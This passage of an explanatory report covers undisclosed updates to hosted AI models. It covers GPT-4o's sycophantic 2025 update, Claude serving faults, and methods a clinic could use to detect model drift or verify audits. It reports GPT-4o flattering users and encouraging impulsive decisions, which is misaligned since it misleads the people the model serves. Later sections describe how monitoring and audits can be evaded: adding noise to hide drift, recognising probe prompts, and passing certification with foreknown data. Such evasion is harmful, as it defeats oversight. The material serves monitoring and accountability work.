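The GPT-4o case is much clearer because OpenAI explained what it had changed. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training and all under the same name. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

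OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that this signal, together with the other changes, weakened the one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. A customer who repeated only the standard tests would probably have approved the update too.

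OpenAI published a short release note on 25 April about better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. It later admitted that its notes hadn't contained enough information, and said it hadn't announced the update more actively because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle". It promised to tell users about future updates, even subtle ones.

### Faults and settings that looked like retraining

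Anthropic traced Claude's decline in August and September 2025 to three faults in its serving software:

- From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an answer in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters.
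- A new piece of code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

These faults produced contradictory complaints. After one misrouted request, the system tended to send the same user's next requests to the same wrong servers, so one person could get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Google Cloud, which also offers Claude, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

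Anthropic's own tests didn't show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the faults it describes would explain the odd characters and the uneven complaints better than deliberate cost-cutting would.

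On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at the Standard and Light levels in ChatGPT, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended level, which people choose when they want more reasoning. Subscribers who chose that level got less reasoning than before for 25 days. OpenAI disclosed both changes in a note dated 4 February, when it restored the Extended level. The company had promised eight months earlier to announce even subtle updates, though it could argue that a setting isn't a model update.

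A programming error also contributed to the Claude Code complaints in the spring of 2026, along with the lower default for reasoning and the instruction to write less. On 26 March, Anthropic started deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. The deletion should have happened once, but it happened again at every later turn of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

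The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in internal tests the lower default had given only slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. Users objected, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. It had begun looking into the complaints in early March but found them hard to tell apart from the usual ones, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Customers using the same models through the API weren't affected, according to InfoQ.

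A fault can also affect the tests used to approve a model. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an error in how the software encoded images for both models. Anyone who tested them on images before the fix may have measured the faulty software. A clinic might have rejected a model that would now pass. If it had approved one, its test results would describe a system that no longer existed, although the replacement was probably better. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

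### How far to trust users' impressions

In 2025 and 2026, users were right that something had got worse but often wrong about the cause. The evidence from 2023 was more mixed, since GPT-4 had certainly changed but the most dramatic figure came from a flawed test. Widespread complaints are therefore a good reason to run a controlled comparison, but they don't reliably predict its result.

Almost everything known about the causes comes from the companies. That probably skews the record towards honest mistakes, because a company that had cut quality to save money would have little reason to publish a detailed account. Chen and colleagues showed from outside that two versions answered differently, but they could only guess why.

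### Should providers have to announce changes?

Providers have a good argument for changing a model before announcing it in an emergency. When GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear on a Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. Delaying the fix to give two weeks' notice would have helped nobody. Announcing a security weakness before fixing it could also help attackers. But these reasons only justify skipping advance notice, not disclosure afterward. OpenAI published its first account within days, and a provider can usually disclose that it has changed something without explaining how to exploit the old version.

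Updating the model behind a name also has benefits. Most customers would rather get a better model without having to do anything, and running many old versions ties up expensive hardware. Keeping everything fixed would also preserve faults, including the error in GPT-6's image encoding. These are reasons to offer aliases that move to newer versions, which many customers will be happy with, but they don't justify withholding a fixed version from customers who need one or failing to tell the others about changes.

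A more practical worry is that customers would ignore frequent notices. If OpenAI had announced every new configuration code, customers would have stopped reading long before the change that mattered to them. Providers therefore have to choose which changes to announce, and their judgement has been unreliable. Even after running tests, OpenAI wrongly expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic wrongly expected less reasoning to do little harm. A rule based on the kind of change would work better than one based on its expected effect. Providers could announce every change to the weights, the system prompt or the default amount of reasoning, and record routine server updates in a log for the few customers who want it.

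The clinic has the most to gain from such a rule, because it knows things about its own use that the vendor doesn't. A vendor might reasonably consider shorter reports an improvement, without knowing that the clinic's radiologists rely on the last paragraph, which lists the model's uncertainties. If the clinic's tests take three months, two weeks' notice wouldn't be enough, so the clinic would also need access to the old version until the tests are done. The notice needn't be a burden to write. OpenAI's note about the image error was three sentences long, one of which advised testing again.

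## Noticing changes and keeping an approval valid

Vendors don't announce every change, so a customer who depends on one version of a model has to watch for changes herself. She can use a canary set, a collection of secret test inputs whose answers she recorded when she approved the model. If the answers shift later, something in the system served under that name has probably changed.

### Repeating the same questions

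The imaginary clinic could watch version 3 as follows:

1. Before approval, it chooses a set of test scans. Nagaraj recommends covering the whole range of expected inputs, with extra ones where a mistake would have serious consequences.
2. It sends each scan to version 3 many times and records how often each answer comes back.
3. It sends the scans again at regular intervals, with the same settings.
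4. It measures how far the new answers have moved from the recorded ones.

A two-sample test would work for the last step. Nagaraj uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. If the approved model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the current model gives it with probability *q*(*y*), then

KL = sum over all answers *y* of *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)).

The result is zero if the two models give each answer with the same frequency, and positive otherwise. Suppose version 3 called one borderline scan suspicious 90% of the time, and the current model does so 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Swapping the two models gives 0.044, so the clinic has to always use the same order. If the current model never gives an answer that version 3 sometimes gave, *q*(*y*) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Testers usually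 avoid this by adding a small amount to every count.

Chance also produces some divergence. If the clinic sends a scan 50 times and there are two possible answers, the KL for an unchanged model will average about 0.01.

The clinic could compare weights instead if the vendor let it see them, but the size of a weight change doesn't reliably predict its effect. In a small simulation, Nagaraj made pairs of weight changes of equal size in different directions, and one changed the model's answers about 2.3 times as much as the other.

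Nagaraj strictly requires test scans to be kept secret, since a vendor could prepare for any it recognised. This is hard with a hosted model, because the vendor receives every scan the clinic sends, including those sent during approval, and will easily notice one that arrives 50 times a week. The clinic could spread its requests over a large pool of scans and reuse each one only once or twice. Better still, if the vendor agreed, an independent party could keep a sealed copy of version 3 and run new scans through it whenever the clinic needed a comparison.

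### Adding up small deviations

A small, lasting change may never produce one reading high enough to stand out from chance. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds the readings up. Each time, the clinic takes the new divergence, subtracts an allowance *κ* for normal variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + divergence − *κ*).

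The clinic raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose it averages the divergence over 20 scans each week. Chance alone gives an average of about 0.010, so the clinic sets *κ* = 0.015 and *h* = 0.030. The vendor changes the model after week 4.

| Week | Average divergence | Minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009 | −0.006 | 0 |
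| 3 | 0.016 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.011 | −0.004 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.022 | +0.007 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.025 | +0.010 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.021 | +0.006 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.024 | +0.009 | 0.032 (alarm) |

No single week reached the threshold of 0.030, but the total passed it in the fourth week after the change. Doubling the threshold would make false alarms rarer and extend the delay to about eight weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Nagaraj suggests accepting an average of one false alarm every 250 business days and using two thresholds. Reaching the lower one would trigger 24 hours of extra testing, and reaching the higher one would require a person to reapprove the model.

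Mathematicians have proved that CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, at least when false alarms are rare. The proof assumes that the tester knows how the readings are distributed before and after the change, and that the test adds up a quantity calculated from both distributions. A clinic that adds up raw divergences instead gets a good test, but not necessarily the best one.

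### Nagaraj's simulations

Nagaraj tried the test on a toy model, a classifier with 24 adjustable weights and 80 test inputs. The test raised no false alarms in 150 runs of 5,000 steps in which the model made only its normal small updates. Nagaraj then added a hidden drift from step 50. The test caught it after 7 steps when the drift was 0.02 per step, after 1 step when it was 0.05, and immediately when it was 0.10.

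These delays don't predict how long a clinic would wait. Nagaraj could calculate the toy model's probabilities exactly, but a clinic has to estimate its own model's probabilities from a limited number of answers. The simulated drift also wasn't designed to evade the test.

A more serious problem is that the simulation compared the model at each step with the model one step earlier, so it could miss gradual drift. The allowance was about 0.000048 per step. If a vendor moves the model steadily in one direction, with a divergence of only 0.00001 per step, each step is below the allowance and the total stays at zero. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so after 100 steps the divergence from the approved model would be about 100² × 0.00001 = 0.1. The clinic should therefore always compare the current model with the one it approved, as in the weekly example. The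 alarm will then keep sounding after a harmless update until the clinic approves the new version, which is reasonable.

### Changes too small to detect

Nagaraj proves that any test of this kind will miss some changes. When the weights are unchanged, the divergence on the canary set is zero. The model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, so a small enough change keeps the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Every real test has a smallest divergence that it can distinguish from noise, so it will miss small enough weight changes in every direction.

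The proof doesn't give the size of this range. In the toy model, with a detection level of 0.001, all 20 random changes of size 0.01 went unnoticed, but every change of size 0.05 was detected. Nobody has worked out the equivalent figures for a large language model.

A very small change to the weights will usually have a small effect on other inputs too, so one undetectable update may do little harm, but many in a row could do more. An update can also have a large effect on inputs that the canary set doesn't cover. If the clinic's test scans all came from adults, the tool's answers on them could stay the same while it got much worse at reading teenagers' scans.

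A vendor could also hide drift by making the model's updates noisier. Nagaraj finds that, for someone tracking the weights over time, doubling the noise quadruples the time needed to detect a steady drift, and taking readings more often doesn't help. Nagaraj therefore recommends inspecting the weights directly from time to time. If the clinic can tolerate 10 units of hidden change in total and assumes the vendor could hide at most 2 units a month, it should inspect every five months. The weakness of this schedule is that nobody can measure the assumed 2 units.

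### Tracking real endpoints

The example clinic would make 1,000 extra requests a week by sending 20 scans 50 times each, about four times its normal traffic. Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect model changes using the log probabilities that some endpoints return with each token. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these values vary slightly between requests, the researchers average them over several replies and compare the averages from two periods. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost \$0.14 a year, compared with \$146 for the MMD test of Gao and colleagues.

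They then watched 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers set a strict threshold because they couldn't confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

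They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis showed that OpenAI's configuration codes change often, so the result may mean that most of those changes barely affect the output. But the strict threshold would also miss small or brief changes.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also stop supporting cheap requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

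*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests endpoints that return only text, using prompts for which two words are almost tied as the first word of the model's answer. At the lowest temperature, a model gives the same first word to most prompts every time. On these prompts it alternates between the two words, and even a tiny change to the model can make it give only one of them. The researchers find these prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers.

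Suppose the clinic has five such prompts and sends each one three times. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word all three times with probability 1/4. The chance of this on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so if it happens, the model has probably changed.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect on 29 January of requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different 14-billion-weight model. Hourly monitoring would cost about \$0.52 per endpoint per year. In a later search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one usable prompt.

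*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach closer to a canary set. Its Stability Monitor repeats a fixed set of prompts, compares the answers over time, and combines the evidence from successive rounds. In controlled tests, it detected changes of model version, compression and serving software. When the researchers monitored one model at several hosts, some hosts were noticeably less stable than others.

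None of these methods identifies the cause of a change or shows whether it is harmful. A dishonest provider could also easily recognise a request that sends only "x" and asks for one token back. But the methods are cheap enough to run all the time, and an alarm can prompt the clinic to repeat its approval tests.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers put automatic checks between a provider's update and their own product, so that an update that fails can't go live without a review. This works only if the old version is still available in the meantime. Sometimes another host still offers it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

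### A chain of version hashes

A vendor can link the hashes of a model's successive versions so that nobody can rewrite the history later. Nagaraj describes a chain in which each entry covers the new weights, the previous entry and the data used for the update:

new entry = Hash(new weights, previous entry, Hash(training data)).

Suppose the vendor gives the clinic its latest entry every month. In December, the vendor wants to hide an embarrassing update from March. If it alters the March weights in its records, the March entry and every later entry change, so the December entry no longer matches the one the clinic holds. An inspector who later gets access to the stored versions can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. Nagaraj slightly changed the third version in a chain of ten, and all eight entries from the third onward changed.

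The protection depends on somebody outside the company holding an entry, because otherwise the vendor can rebuild the entire chain from March onwards and present it as the original. Even with an entry held outside, the log may be incomplete, as a provider's log of its outputs may be, and the vendor could have listed data it never used for training.

Above all, the chain can't show which model is answering customers. The vendor could log a well-behaved version 3 every month and run something else on its servers, and every hash would still be correct because the logged model exists. To connect the log to the service, the clinic needs evidence from the answers themselves, such as hardware attestation or responses to secret questions.

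### Proving how a model was trained

The clinic might accept version 3.1 more readily if the vendor could prove that it made 3.1 by training version 3 only on the data it listed. In 2021, researchers proposed a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy.

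Since nobody can repeat training exactly, a proof-of-learning checker has to accept an approximate match. By 2022, researchers had exploited this tolerance to produce false training records that passed the check and took much less computation than real training. Others then found attacks that needed even less computation, and argued that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. Proof-of-learning in its original form therefore does not protect against a dishonest developer.

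More recent systems monitor the training as it happens. In Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues' *AIBoMGen* (2026), the developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings to a neutral platform, which runs the training, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. In tests, the system reliably detected later changes to the files and added very little to the running time.

Developers can't run their own code on the platform because they could use it to falsify the record. As a result, the prototype handles only a few approved kinds of training, such as classifying images, and is far from able to train a large language model. Everyone also has to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

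Other systems, including Atlas, run the training in a trusted execution environment, so people rely on the hardware instead. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this ties developers to particular chips. With either approach, the record covers the training but doesn't show which model the vendor later deploys.

### Passing the audit with the right model

Even if all of these problems were solved and the clinic could confirm that every report came from the exact model an auditor had certified, the certificate itself might still be misleading.

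Some cryptographic schemes let a vendor prove that its model reached a certain score on an auditor's data without revealing the weights. The vendor commits to the model during the audit and can later prove that each answer comes from the same one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could pass such an audit with over 99% accuracy and then get less than 30% right on new samples of the same kind. This happened because the vendor had known the audit data before committing to a model, even though the proof was valid and nobody had switched the model. Six of the nine recent certification schemes that the paper examined were at least partly vulnerable.

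A score on data the vendor has already seen is therefore weak evidence, however strong the cryptography is. The vendor should have to commit to its model first. The auditor should then test the model on data that played no part in building it, and shouldn't reuse that data if the vendor could learn much of it during the audit. Public benchmarks fail this standard, and so do test scans the clinic sent the vendor last year.

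The clinic would need only a few new scans to detect a gap as large as the one in the experiment. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a six in a million chance of getting ten fresh scans right in a row. Telling 95% accuracy from 99% takes a couple of hundred scans, and somebody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each one. Establishing those diagnoses is a large part of the work of approving a model again after every update.

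A canary set can't replace these fresh scans, because it only shows whether the model still answers as it did at approval. A model that was bad from the start would pass every month.

### When a change requires notice or a new approval

In the United States, a medical device maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the company will assess them. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Older summaries may describe an earlier version, which the agency presented in a webinar in January 2025.

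A company can make the changes described in its plan without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's guidance also covers which changes still need a new submission. Companies are legally required to get clearance for significant changes, although the guidance itself isn't binding.

The clinic's vendor might have a plan to retrain its tool every quarter on new scans, as long as the tool's sensitivity stays above a stated level. Version 3.1 could then be lawful under the existing FDA clearance, even though the clinic tested only version 3. The clinic should ask whether the vendor has such a plan, and the contract should require notice of each update made under it.

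Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Roughly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or gives it a new purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count, much as under an FDA plan. Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes responsible as its provider. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review.

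The European Commission has published a rough threshold for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns extra training and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. For example, a reseller could rewrite the system prompt without using any computing power for training.

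Nagaraj's proposals build on 2011 guidance for US banks on checking their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, banks should validate a model before first using it, except in cases such as an urgent business need, and keep monitoring it afterwards. How often they validate it again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

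The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to write credit reports therefore has to rely on its general risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

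Under all of these rules, the company that made a change judges how important it was, and outsiders can rarely check. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models over an API. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in those results. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. A closer link is possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available.

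Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- If a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous new ability, the provider has to evaluate it again.
- If its answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold, the provider has to update its documentation.
- If the provider changes a component such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the amount of reasoning, it has to log the change publicly within a fixed time.

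Setting the thresholds would take careful work, and a provider might tune its model to the test prompts. The rule for components is the easiest to apply because it needs no threshold.

Contract terms may also keep customers from checking for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. They recommend legal protection for tests done in good faith for research or auditing. A clinic that monitors a tool it pays for is hardly a competitor, but it would be wise to get written permission for its canary tests before it signs.
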